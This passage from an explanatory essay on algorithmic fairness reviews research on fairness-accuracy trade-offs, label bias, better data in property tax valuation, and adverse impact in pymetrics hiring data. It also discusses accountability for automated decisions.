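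Better prediction reduces some of these losses in accuracy, since a perfect model already satisfies equalised odds, but it doesn't remove the loss from statistical parity. In the loan example, a perfect model would approve 300 people in group A and 200 in group B. To equalise the selection rates, the lender would have to make at least 100 wrong decisions, which limits accuracy to 90%. This ten-point loss is larger than the imperfect model's loss of six points.

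Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, studied judges who decide whom to detain before trial. Without a fairness requirement, the rule that best balances crime prevented against people detained is to detain everyone whose risk of committing a violent crime is above a single cut-off. They proved that under statistical parity, or under equal false positive rates, the best rule has a separate cut-off for each group. This holds for statistical parity because the rule must detain the same share of each group, and detaining the riskiest people within that share prevents the most crime.

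For false positive rates, the argument starts from any rule that detains some lower-risk people while releasing higher-risk people from the same group. The court can release some of the lower-risk people and detain more of the higher-risk people without detaining any more people who would not have offended. This change prevents more crime, so the original rule was not the best. The argument also works when the false positive rates only have to be within some distance of each other.

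Unlike the conflicts in the impossibility theorems, this one can arise even when two groups have the same base rate. If their average risk is the same but one group has more people at the high end, a court that applies a single cut-off will usually detain more of that group.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues then estimated how much is lost by imposing fairness requirements, using data on 3,377 defendants from Broward County. They trained their own risk model without race as an input and compared rules that each detained 30% of defendants. A single risk cut-off for everyone detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. The table shows the results for each requirement.

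| Requirement | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants | Detainees whom a single cut-off would release |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

The figures are averages over 100 random splits of the data, with only about 1,000 defendants in each test set, so they are rough. But they describe the harm more concretely than a drop in accuracy does, because they refer to people who go to jail when they would otherwise have gone home, and to others who become victims of violence.

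### What determines the size of the cost

Corbett-Davies and colleagues show that there is usually a cost. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, worked out what it depends on. When the aim is accuracy, their formula comes to

accuracy lost = 2 × average of |p − ½| over all applicants,

where p is an applicant's chance of repaying, and anyone whose decision stays the same counts as zero. In the loan example, the first step changes the decision for 50 people with an average chance of 40%. Each is 0.1 from the cut-off, so the loss is 2 × 50 × 0.1 / 1,000, or one point.

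A fairness requirement therefore reduces accuracy only slightly if few decisions have to change, or if the applicants affected were near the cutoff for approval. It doesn't reduce accuracy at all if the most accurate model already meets the requirement. Menon and Williamson describe the loss in terms of how closely the chance of repaying is related to group membership. The loss is small if the features that predict repayment reveal little about an applicant's group, and large if they predict both.

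They also proved that the frontier is convex for the statistical parity difference, so each further point of fairness reduces accuracy by at least as much as the one before. They warn that this result doesn't extend to the disparate impact ratio.

Their result also shows how to narrow the gap in selection rates with the least loss of accuracy. With two groups of equal size, the lender should move both cut-offs by the same amount in opposite directions, for instance to 60% for group A and 40% for group B. With these cut-offs, refusing one more person in group A loses as much accuracy as approving one more in group B. If the lender doesn't know who belongs to which group, the most accurate fair rule gives each person a cut-off that rises with the probability that they belong to the favoured group, so the rule can still depend on race when race is left out of the data.

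Later work extends these results. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) derives the most accurate classifier under a chosen limit on the gap in selection rates between groups, and *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) covers several sensitive attributes at once. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) shows that a developer can reach the same optimum during training by weighting mistakes differently in each group.

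### The frontier over all possible decision rules

Wilms and Heitz give the most general version in *Fairness vs Performance* (FAccT, 2026). They assign the decision maker a payoff for each of the four outcomes in the table of decisions, and assign separate payoffs to the people affected. A fairness score then compares the average payoffs of the affected groups. If approval is worth 1 to everyone and refusal 0, the score is the gap in selection rates. Other payoffs can represent the harm of a loan that the borrower can't repay.

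One proof shows that every point on the Pareto frontier is a set of group-specific cut-offs on people's chances of success. This holds for partial as well as full fairness, and for fairness aims other than equality, such as doing the best for the worst-off group. Earlier results on partial fairness covered only particular metrics. The result holds because, unless a group's rule is already a cut-off, the decision maker can raise its own payoff by swapping some approvals within the group, without changing the group's average payoff.

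Because the theorem covers every rule that uses the same features, no fairness repair to such a rule can do better than the frontier, whether it changes the data, the training or the outputs. Calculating the frontier requires only the distribution of chances in each group, which is easier to estimate than each person's chance. An auditor could use the frontier to measure how far an existing system falls short of it.

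Wilms and Heitz used the Adult data to compare adjusting the cut-offs of a simple logistic regression with a published method that searches for good compromises during training. Adjusting the cut-offs gave a better frontier between fairness and accuracy. The other method had no access to the sensitive attribute, but its decisions still roughly followed group-specific cut-offs. This is only one example, but it fits the theory.

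The theorem applies to one fairness score at a time, so it does not cover equalised odds, which needs two. This limit is consistent with Hardt and colleagues' finding that equalised odds can require randomised decisions, because the rules on Wilms and Heitz's frontier are deterministic.

### Metrics that favour people with lower chances of success

A cut-off normally means approving the people above it, but Wilms and Heitz show that under some metrics the optimal rule for a group is to approve the people below it. The payoffs in their example could describe a medical treatment. Treating a patient who has the disease is worth 1 to the patient and 1 to the provider. Treating a patient who does not have it is worth −1 to the patient, because of side effects, and −0.5 to the provider. The average chance of disease is 45% in one group and 62.5% in the other, and the aim is to equalise the average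 benefit between them.

Without a limit on the gap between the groups' average benefits, the provider treats everyone whose chance of disease is above 33%, and the second group benefits more on average. To narrow the gap, the provider often loses least by lowering the higher average. Refusing a patient with a 90% chance of disease reduces the second group's total benefit by 0.8, and the provider loses 0.85. Refusing one with a 55% chance reduces it by only 0.1, and the provider loses 0.325. Per unit of benefit removed, the provider therefore loses about a third as much by refusing the patient who needs treatment more. Once the permitted gap falls below 0.18, the optimal rule treats people in the second group only if their chance of disease is *below* a cut-off.

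*Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2022), which Heitz wrote with Joachim Baumann and Anikó Hannák, found the same problem with requiring equal precision across groups. A lender could bring group A's precision down to group B's 84% by refusing 55 of group A's safest borrowers. The metric would then show no gap, but nobody in group B would be better off. Also requiring equal repayment rates among the refused is worse, because the optimal rule then treats people unfairly within every group but one.

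Wilms and Heitz measure benefits because what a decision does to people matters more than the decision itself, which seems right. But a developer who does the same may end up with a metric that rewards refusing the people who would gain most. Selection rates, true positive rates and false positive rates are cruder, but the optimal rule under them always starts by approving the people in each group who are most likely to succeed. A developer could also keep the benefit metric, forbid rules that refuse those who would gain most, and accept a worse trade-off frontier. The danger is greatest with an opaque model trained to optimise the metric, because it could learn such a rule without anyone noticing.

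### A test on 11,000 models

The theorems assume perfect knowledge of people's chances, so real models might behave differently. Since 2016, hundreds of papers have claimed to improve on Hardt and colleagues' method of adjusting cut-offs. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) argues that the comparisons were often unfair because researchers typically made the cut-off method close the gap completely while their own methods left some of it open, and because the methods started from models of different quality.

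Cruz and Hardt solved the first problem with an algorithm that adjusts cut-offs to leave a gap of any chosen size. They solved the second with "unprocessing", which means resetting a model's cut-offs for each group to maximise accuracy, ignoring fairness. They did this to every model, including those trained to be fair, to see how good the underlying scores were. They then picked the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, adjusted its cut-offs to reach each level of fairness, and compared the results with all the original models on new data.

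They paired four standard types of model with five fairness repairs that change the data or the training. Together with the unrepaired models, this made 20 combinations. They trained 50 versions of each combination in each of 11 settings, for a total of 11,000 models. Ten settings used five large datasets from a US census survey, with either four racial groups or two, and the last used a medical survey of 49,075 people. They left out COMPAS and German Credit, two of the most popular datasets in fairness research, because of flaws in the data.

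In every setting, the most accurate model, once its cut-offs were adjusted, matched or beat all the other models at every level of fairness, within the margin of error. The adjustment itself usually took seconds, while one of the rival methods took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model.

This is strong evidence that elaborate fairness methods rarely beat adjusting the cut-offs of a good model. Hardt was testing a method he had co-invented, but he and his co-author published their code and results for others to check. The experiment covered only tabular data and equalised odds, and adjusting cut-offs is known not to be the best approach in some cases.

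Cruz and Hardt's results are weaker evidence that fairness reduces accuracy. When they compared only Black and white people, the most accurate model in two of the five census datasets had a gap in error rates of less than one percentage point, which left almost nothing to correct. When they compared four groups, the most accurate scores in three of the five datasets came from a model that had been adjusted for fairness. The adjustment had apparently improved the predictions, perhaps because some adjustment methods use much more computing power.

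### What the view assumes

The argument holds only if the recorded outcomes are correct, because accuracy is measured as agreement with them. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that arrests are an imperfect record of crime, and that heavier policing of minority neighbourhoods could make white defendants look safer than they are. They add that this matters less for serious crimes than for minor offences, because serious crimes are less likely to be observed in a biased way. When the recorded outcomes are biased, some of the accuracy lost by making a model fairer is only agreement with that bias.

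This view also assumes that the data are fixed. The theorems compare rules that use the same features, so they don't cover what a lender could achieve by collecting better ones. Hardt and colleagues recommend adjusting cut-offs only when investing in better features and more data is no longer an option.

Finally, the model has to be close to the best possible. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) calls this a strong assumption. Hardt and colleagues did prove that a fair rule built from nearly optimal scores is itself nearly optimal. But nobody can observe a person's true chance of repaying, so a developer can't be sure how close a model is to optimal. If 30 of the first 50 people approved in group B would have repaid, instead of 20, the original cut-off was too strict. Lowering it would have raised accuracy from 86% to 87% while narrowing the gap in selection rates by ten points.

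## The view that the cost is usually avoidable

Many researchers expect real models to resemble the last case, where a lower cut-off makes the lender's decisions both fairer and more accurate. They doubt that many models already predict as well as possible, and they attribute most measured losses in accuracy to wrong outcomes in the data, too little information about some people, or a weak initial model.

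### When the recorded outcomes are wrong

Errors in the recorded outcomes can make a fairness correction appear to reduce accuracy when it actually improves it. Suppose the lender records a loan as unpaid if any instalment was late, and people in group B more often have irregular wages. The lender lowers group B's cut-off, approves 50 more people, and records 20 as repaying and 30 as not repaying, a net loss of ten correct decisions. If ten of those 30 in fact paid late but in full, the change led to 30 correct decisions and 20 wrong ones, a net gain of ten.

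Testing this idea requires data with two sets of outcomes, one more trustworthy than the other. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) used a dataset of 856 school pupils that contains both their actual results and other people's guesses about them. The researchers assume that the guesses are far more biased. They trained neural networks on the guesses, applied a range of fairness repairs, and tested the models against both sets of outcomes. Fairer models were less accurate when tested against the guesses, which is the usual finding, but more accurate when tested against the actual results. The repairs that offered the best compromise on the guesses did worse on the actual results, so a developer who tested only against the guesses, as is usual, would have chosen a worse repair.

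The dataset is small, and its training labels were a likely source of bias. The experiment most resembles a hiring model trained on managers' past choices. A lender that trains on repayment records, by contrast, has better labels than guesses. The result also does little to weaken Cruz and Hardt's comparison of 11,000 models, because most of those models used a US census survey whose labels, according to Defrance and colleagues, are not biased.

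Wrong labels distort fairness metrics as well as accuracy. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes experiments that changed some of a disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones before training. Even a modest number of changes noticeably lowered the group's true positive rate and harmed fairness much more than underrepresenting the group in the data did.

Worse, a developer may not notice if the gap between groups is measured against corrupted labels. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) calls this the "biased ruler effect". In one test of models that outline objects in images, the researchers raised label corruption from 50% to 75%. The gap measured against the corrupted labels narrowed from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the true gap grew from 5.5% to 17.0%. With labels like these, developers can't conclude that a repair did harm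 because accuracy fell, or that it helped because the gap narrowed.

Defrance and colleagues acknowledge that datasets with a second, better set of labels are rare and often small. In *Don't Throw It Away!*, Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues (2022) explain the shortage with the example of a university that wants to admit the students with the most potential. Nobody can observe potential, so the university relies on grades, which may reflect discrimination as well as ability. It also sees university grades only for the students it admitted. A lender has a more direct measure of what it wants to predict, but it also lacks that measure for the people it refused.

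### When the data describe one group less well

A loss of accuracy can also come from the features a model uses, even if every recorded outcome is correct. In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2020) give the example of an exam on which qualified candidates in the privileged group average 4 and unqualified ones average 0. In the unprivileged group the averages are 4 and 1, so the scores of qualified and unqualified candidates overlap more. Scores vary around each average with a standard deviation of 1, and half of each group is qualified.

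The most accurate cut-off lies halfway between the two averages, at 2 for the privileged group and 2.5 for the unprivileged group. At these cut-offs, the employer accepts 97.7% of qualified candidates in the privileged group but only 93.3% in the unprivileged group. Lowering the unprivileged group's cut-off to 2 equalises these rates but also lets in more unqualified candidates, so accuracy in that group falls from 93.3% to 90.9%.

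Dutta and colleagues prove that the loss occurs whenever the features separate qualified from unqualified people better in one group than in the other. They also prove that there is always an "ideal" version of the unprivileged group's data on which the fair rule is the most accurate one. In the example, unqualified candidates in the ideal data average 0 instead of 1. A cut-off of 2 is then right 97.7% of the time, and no other cut-off does better. (The proofs use Chernoff information, an approximation to the lowest achievable error rate. The percentages here follow from the same score distributions.)

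Dutta and colleagues note that many different ideal datasets could make the same rule optimal, and their proof doesn't show that any of them describes real people. An employer who adopts the lower cut-off today will still hire the extra unqualified candidates.

Their result about extra information is more useful in practice. A new feature makes a group's outcomes easier to predict if and only if it carries information about the outcome that the existing features lack. Suppose the employer gives the unprivileged group a second test, on which qualified candidates average 2 and unqualified ones average 1.

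| Data on the unprivileged group | Accuracy of the best rule | Accuracy with equal true positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Exam only | 93.3% | 90.9% |
| Exam and second test | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Ideal data | 97.7% | 97.7% |

The second test makes the fair rule more accurate and reduces the loss from 2.4 points to 1.6. Some loss remains because the employer can still judge the privileged group more accurately.

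### Better data in property tax

US property tax provides a much larger test of whether better information improves both accuracy and fairness. Counties estimate what each home would sell for and tax the owner in proportion. A county that knows little about individual homes overvalues cheap ones and undervalues expensive ones, because its estimates cluster around the local average. Owners of cheap homes then pay a larger share of their home's value in tax than owners of expensive homes do.

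*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) examined 26 million home sales from 2018 to 2023 in 2,844 counties. Valuations were biased against cheaper homes in 98% of counties. The researchers then ran two experiments to test the effect of giving valuation models more information. The table counts a county as changed only if both accuracy and fairness changed by a statistically significant amount.

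| Information added | Counties tested | Changed | Both improved | One improved, one worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 more features of each home | 2,059 | 908 | 907 | 1 |
| Census data on the neighbourhood | 1,619 | 238 | 229 | 9 |

The headline finding that accuracy and fairness improved together in over 99% of cases comes from the experiment with extra home features, where both improved in 907 of the 908 counties that changed. Those 907 were 44% of the counties tested. The researchers built both models in that experiment, and both were simple. The census experiment is better evidence about practice because it started from the counties' own valuations. In that experiment, accuracy and fairness both improved in about one county in seven, and there were few trade-offs.

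In this study, fairness means taxing cheap and expensive homes in proportion to their value, rather than parity between groups. A perfect estimate of every home's price would be perfectly fair by this standard, but a perfect loan model would fail statistical parity if base rates differed between groups. Using the census data lowered valuations, on average, in neighbourhoods where more than about 30% of residents are Black, but the researchers had no data on the race of individual owners.

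Even under this kind of fairness, greater accuracy doesn't guarantee a fairer result. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed against their valuations four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. A successful appeal can improve accuracy by correcting an overvaluation, while shifting more of the tax onto cheaper homes.

The labels may also be biased. Smith and colleagues cite research finding that homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods were valued at up to 23% less than comparable homes elsewhere. A model that predicts sale prices perfectly would reproduce that difference.

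Many counties also had plenty of room to improve. In a 2019 survey, only 16% of assessors' offices used automated valuation models. Smith and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold where valuations are already close to the best possible.

### When there are only a few places to allocate

Sometimes a repair costs little even when nobody improves the data. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, reported this in four programmes with limited resources:

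- mental health outreach for 500 people at risk of returning to jail in Johnson County, Kansas
- safety inspections of apartment buildings in San Jose, California
- support for 10,000 students at risk of dropping out of school in El Salvador
- help for 1,000 school fundraising requests at risk of failing, a programme the researchers imagined using public data.

Before any adjustment, true positive rates differed widely between groups. In the jail programme, the rate for white people was 40% to 100% higher than for Black people. The researchers gave each group its own cut-off to equalise the rates, kept the number of places the same, and tested the result on later data. In all four settings, precision, here the share of places that went to people or projects with a real need, changed by no more than one percentage point, which in the jail programme is five people out of 500.

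Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the small number of places explains this. When a programme can help only the people with the highest scores, those just above and just below the cut-off are all likely to need help, so swapping some for others wastes few places. This fits Menon and Williamson's formula, in which the loss depends on how far the affected people's scores are from the cut-off. Supporters of the opposing view also recommend group-specific cut-offs, but the two camps disagree about how large a loss to expect from them.

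Rodolfa and colleagues did not test their explanation. They expect larger losses where a programme has many places, or where the features are much less predictive for one group. A lender that approves half its applicants is therefore outside the conditions they studied.

### Objections to the idea of a trade-off

Some critics think the problem starts with how researchers pose the question. Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, identify four assumptions that often go unexamined:

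- Fairness and accuracy are inherently opposed.
- Mathematical equality is an adequate model of fairness.
- Researchers can measure both without considering history.
- Collecting more data on marginalised people is a reasonable way to ease the conflict.

Cooper and Abrams point out that accuracy usually means only agreement with the labels. If a bank once marked qualified Black applicants as likely defaulters, a model that repeats the bank's mistakes will appear accurate. They also object that researchers talk about the "cost of fairness" when they could equally talk about the "cost of accuracy". The usual phrase puts the burden of proof on people who want fairer decisions.

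They are right about the wording, but drawing a Pareto frontier doesn't imply a conflict. If one model is best on both counts, the frontier is a single point. Their objection to collecting more data is a greater challenge to the view that the cost is avoidable, because people who hold that view rely mainly on better data to avoid it. Dutta and colleagues anticipated the objection, arguing that job and loan applicants often welcome the chance to provide more evidence, and that a developer can collect the extra features from everyone. Collecting them from everyone answers the charge of singling out one group, but someone who badly needs a loan is not entirely free to withhold information.

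Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, goes further and calls a general trade-off a myth. Models predict a measurable proxy for what people care about. Courts care about reoffending, for example, but risk tools predict rearrest. Cofone cites a meta-analysis that found police consistently more likely to arrest Black suspects than white ones. A fairness adjustment that makes a tool worse at predicting rearrest might therefore make it better at predicting reoffending. Cofone acknowledges that the adjustment could also correct too little or too much.

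This argument is relevant to Corbett-Davies and colleagues' estimate that equal detention rates would raise violent crime by released defendants by 9%. They expect less bias in arrests for serious crimes, so the disagreement is partly about how large the error in the data is.

Cofone accepts that a trade-off is real when three conditions all hold: the fairness metric ignores whether decisions are correct, the predicted outcome closely tracks what matters, and the records of that outcome are unbiased. A model that detects skin cancer from images could meet all three, because biopsies provide reliable labels. If melanoma is more common among people with lighter skin, requiring the model to flag equal shares of lighter-skinned and darker-skinned patients would cause missed cancers or needless biopsies.

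The condition about the fairness metric is too strict. Cofone argues that equalised odds can't conflict with accuracy because the metric consists of error rates, but a developer may have to accept more errors to equalise those rates. In the loan example, equalising the odds lowered accuracy from 86% to 85%, and in Dutta and colleagues' exam example, achieving equal opportunity also lowered accuracy. The conditions about the outcome are more convincing, and a developer can investigate whether they hold.

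### Where the two views part

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing a fairer model with different alternatives. Suppose the lender adds records of rent payments and trains a new model. Accuracy rises from 86% to 89%, and the equal opportunity difference falls from 10 points to 6. The lender then closes the remaining gap, which lowers accuracy to 88%. The final model is fairer and more accurate than the original, so the loss of accuracy looks avoidable. But fairness appears to reduce accuracy if the final model is compared with the new model before the gap was closed, which was one point more accurate. Both comparisons are correct. The original model was inside the frontier, where a developer can improve both fairness and accuracy. If the final model is on the frontier, any further gain in fairness must reduce accuracy.

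A developer can see whether an existing model can be improved by searching for a better one and checking that the improvement isn't due to chance. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024) developed a statistical test for this in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*. An analyst trains a candidate model on part of the data, then uses the rest to check whether it is fairer than the existing model and more accurate for each group. The analyst repeats this with several random splits and reports the median result, which makes it harder to present one lucky split as proof.

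Auerbach and colleagues applied the test to data on 48,784 patients at a large hospital, which used an algorithm to choose the 3% of patients who would automatically join a programme of intensive support. On average, the Black patients it chose had 6.5 chronic illnesses in the following year and the white patients had 5.1, so Black patients had to be sicker to get a place. A new model trained to predict illness chose sicker patients in both groups and nearly closed the gap, with averages of 7.6 and 7.4. The test supported a reduction in the gap of up to 64% with no loss of accuracy.

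The hospital's algorithm had predicted the cost of care instead of illness. When Auerbach and colleagues redefined accuracy as choosing patients with high costs, they could no longer establish that accuracy and fairness could be improved together. The algorithm was clearly inside the frontier when the target was illness, but may have been close to it when the target was cost. They caution that failing to find a better model doesn't prove that none exists, since another search method might find one.

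Simpler measurements can also show that a cost is avoidable:

| What to measure | Sign that the cost is avoidable |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and gaps after adding features or training data | Accuracy rises and the gaps narrow |
| Repayment among people just below each group's cut-off | More than half would repay |
| Decisions compared with carefully checked outcomes for a sample of people | A repair lowers accuracy on the usual records but not on the checked ones |
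| The most accurate model available, with its cut-offs adjusted for fairness | It beats the current model on both counts |

A better model can't always remove the cost. Under statistical parity, even a perfect model of the loan applicants would have to give up ten points of accuracy, because the groups' base rates differ. Anyone who considers that cost avoidable has to argue that the base rates are wrong or that the lender should predict something else. Rateike and colleagues, for example, assume that potential is equally distributed across social groups, which implies that the best admission decisions satisfy statistical parity. That assumption is reasonable for a university looking for potential, but harder to defend for loan repayment, which depends on the money people actually have.

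It is also unclear how many models in use are well inside the frontier. The property tax study covers most US counties, but it provides little evidence about lenders, employers or courts. The most useful new data would show what happens to people whom a model would normally refuse. A lender could approve a small random share of them and record who repays, which would show whether its cut-offs are too strict and for whom. Some of those loans would fail, which would hurt both the lender and the borrowers. In hiring and criminal justice, researchers would also need a second, more reliable record of outcomes to repeat Defrance and colleagues' comparison on far more than 856 people.

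## The view that metrics alone do not make developers accountable

Suppose the lender runs that experiment, finds better cut-offs and publishes its new fairness metrics. A good borrower whom the model still rejects cannot learn from these metrics who is responsible for the decision, why it was made or how to get it changed.

### What accountability requires

Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue*, divide accountability into responsibility, auditability and redress. They reviewed 64 academic and other sources and listed 11 things an organisation should have in place. The last column below applies the list to the loan example.

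| Part | What the catalogue lists | What the lender could record |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Named roles, an oversight committee, a stated tolerance for risk, staff training and tests of competence | Who chose the fairness metric, and who accepted a 24-point gap in selection rates |
| Auditability | Histories of the data, the model and the whole system, and regular audits | Which data and model version produced each figure, and which other cut-offs the lender considered |
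| Redress | A way to report problems and get a response, and backup systems | Each complaint about a refusal, the time taken to answer it and whether the decision changed |

Most of the catalogue's metrics are yes-or-no questions, a limitation that Xia and colleagues acknowledge. A lender with a complaints form that nobody reads would get the same mark as one that corrects wrong refusals within a week. Measuring the share of refusals overturned on appeal would distinguish the two lenders.

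*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) defines accountability as a relationship with a "forum", such as a regulator or the public, that can demand information, discuss it and impose a sanction. By this definition, a lender that publishes all its metrics is transparent, but it is accountable only if a forum can penalise it.

It can be hard to work out whom to penalise. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) describe four obstacles in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, starting with "many hands". If a lender buys its model from a vendor that trained it on a third company's data, each of the three can blame the others. Companies can also dismiss harmful errors as unavoidable bugs, blame the computer, or claim ownership of a system while disclaiming liability for it.

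*Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Douglas and Lu, 2023) catalogues ten interactions between aims such as accuracy, fairness and privacy. It leaves out accountability, partly because accountability is hard to quantify and partly because it overlaps with transparency. A Pareto frontier needs a number for each aim, so there is no standard frontier between fairness and accountability. A developer could count how many of Xia and colleagues' 11 items it has, but that would give a backup system the same weight as a complaints process. Conflicts between fairness and accountability are easier to see in particular repairs.

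### Repairs that are hard to justify to the people affected

Separate cut-offs for each group are often the most accurate fix, but they treat similar people differently. If the lender sets them at 60% for group A and 40% for group B, it approves a group B applicant with a 50% chance of repaying and refuses a group A applicant with the same chance. The refused applicant can fairly say that being in group B would have changed the decision.

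US law calls this disparate treatment when the groups are defined by a protected characteristic such as race. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores for different races or sexes on employment tests. Kun describes the usual precaution of keeping such attributes out of the model. That doesn't resolve the disparity for good borrowers in group B, whom the lender's original model refuses twice as often as those in group A.

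A ban on separate cut-offs may also encourage fixes that are harder to examine. Wilms and Heitz's test showed that a model can roughly follow group-specific cut-offs without using the sensitive attribute. A lender with explicit cut-offs can state its policy in one sentence, and a court can decide whether it is lawful. If a similar policy is implicit in a model's parameters, the court may never learn that it exists.

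Equalised odds sometimes requires random decisions, which leave some people refused without any reason. If a lender approves ten of 20 identical applicants by lot, nothing about the other ten explains their refusal. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) holds that procedural justice requires people to know the main reasons for a decision, because they need them to spot errors and object. The lender can explain the lottery and record each draw, so an auditor could check that it wasn't rigged. But a refused applicant can't use that explanation to correct a mistake or prepare a better application.

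The lender could avoid the lottery by aiming for equal opportunity instead and accepting unequal false positive rates. Whether that is better depends on how many people the lottery would affect and how much harm the extra false positives do.

Even when a decision has a reason, the explanation may be wrong. Developers often explain a complex model with a simpler one that imitates it, and Sanderson and colleagues warn that the simpler model may not reflect how the original works. Other researchers have shown that a developer can build a simpler model that matches most of an unfair model's decisions yet makes that model look fair.

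In the loan example, the model wrongly refuses 40 good borrowers in group B. A stand-in that approved 20 of them but otherwise copied every decision would still agree with the model 98% of the time. Its true positive rate would be 90% in both groups, so its equal opportunity difference would be zero, compared with ten points for the model. An auditor should therefore calculate fairness metrics from the model's own decisions, however closely the stand-in matches them.

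Developers also take a risk when they measure fairness and keep the result. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, explain that under US employment law, evidence of adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation and can count against an employer in court. Such evidence does not prove that the employer broke the law, because liability may also depend on whether a less discriminatory alternative was available. But an employer that measures adverse impact may be easier to sue than one that never does, because it has the figure on file.

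### How pooling hides gaps

A developer can also report a correct figure that conceals the problem. Suppose a vendor screens applicants for two jobs, with these invented results.

| | First group selected | Second group selected | Second group's rate divided by first group's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job X | 80 of 100 (80%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Job Y | 60 of 300 (20%) | 14 of 100 (14%) | 0.70 |
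| Both jobs pooled | 140 of 400 (35%) | 194 of 400 (48.5%) | 1.39 |

The second group does worse in each job but better overall. This is mainly because three-quarters of its members applied for job X, which accepts most people, while three-quarters of the first group applied for job Y, which rejects most.

Under the US standard that Bommasani and colleagues use, a ratio below 0.8 counts as adverse impact only if the gap is too large to put down to chance. The test for chance is

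z = gap in selection rates / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

where p is the selection rate for both groups together and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants. The gap counts as statistically significant if z is at least 1.96. Job X has a z of 3.6, so it shows adverse impact against the second group. Job Y has a lower ratio but a z of only 1.3, because few people were selected. In the pooled data, the first group's rate is 0.72 times the second's, with a z of 3.9. An auditor who saw only the pooled data would report adverse impact against the wrong group.

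Auditors are tempted to pool jobs because small samples can hide a real gap. For Job Y, the same difference in selection rates would have been statistically significant with three times as many applicants. An auditor can get a larger sample without mixing jobs by combining several years of data for the same position.

### Adverse impact in four million job applications

Bommasani and colleagues found that pooling hid gaps in real hiring data. They studied pymetrics, a vendor that has job applicants play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in the pymetrics database. The model then recommends applicants who play like those employees, and employers usually reject the rest.

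The data covered about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants, the highest rate for any racial group, and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio of these two rates, 0.90, passes the four-fifths rule, in line with an earlier pooled analysis by pymetrics' own researchers, but the results by position were different.

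| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio to white selection rate, all positions pooled | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.62% | 5.32% |
| Applicants who applied to at least one such position | 30.70% | 18.53% |
| Applications sent to such positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Extra recommendations if rates had matched the most selected group's | 11,513 | 29,320 |

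Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, describes the 26% figure as a share of Black applicants, but it is a share of their applications. The share of applicants is 31%.

Even grouping positions by occupation hid nearly all the adverse impact. The exception was architecture and engineering, where the ratio was 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

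The percentages of positions are fairly conservative, because Bommasani and colleagues applied a statistical correction to account for positions that would fail by chance when hundreds are tested. Without it, 17.6% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants. About 60% of applicants did not report their race, which left many positions with too little data to test. The researchers also had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so they can't say whether the models were good at choosing staff or whether a fairer model would have worked as well. Results might differ for vendors that screen CVs instead of using games.

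Pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before use. In a study the company funded, outside researchers confirmed that the seven models they inspected had been trained with limits on adverse impact. Kun cites a 2020 audit and presents the company as an example of good accountability. One possible reason for the later results is that real applicants differed from the people in the test data. Checking how a vendor trains its models is useful, but it can't replace checking what happens to applicants.

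The study also found a harm that no single employer could have measured. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any of them, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. Each employer might pass every fairness metric on its own applicants, and none is responsible for the others' decisions. Here the problem of many hands affects the same people repeatedly.

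### Why outsiders need metrics

The hiring study is also good evidence for the opposing view, that metrics make outside scrutiny possible. The researchers exposed the gaps with the disparate impact ratio, one of the simplest metrics available. ProPublica also relied on error rates when it challenged COMPAS. Sanderson and colleagues note that openness about a system can reveal unfairness and create pressure to correct it. Without figures, a regulator would have to rely on anecdotes or the developer's assurances.

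*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes criticism of the belief that a system must be fair if it satisfies the chosen criteria. Critics want someone to examine the reasons behind a decision and how much weight each received. This is a strong objection to using a metric as a final verdict, but a weak one to using it as evidence. The pooled ratio reassured pymetrics, but when outsiders calculated the same ratio for each position, the results gave them a reason to investigate.

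*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes overall results, which the public can examine, from an explanation of one result, which is owed to the person affected. Fairness metrics provide only the overall results. A rejected applicant who learns that the position had a ratio of 0.75 has grounds for suspicion, but still doesn't know why the model rejected them.

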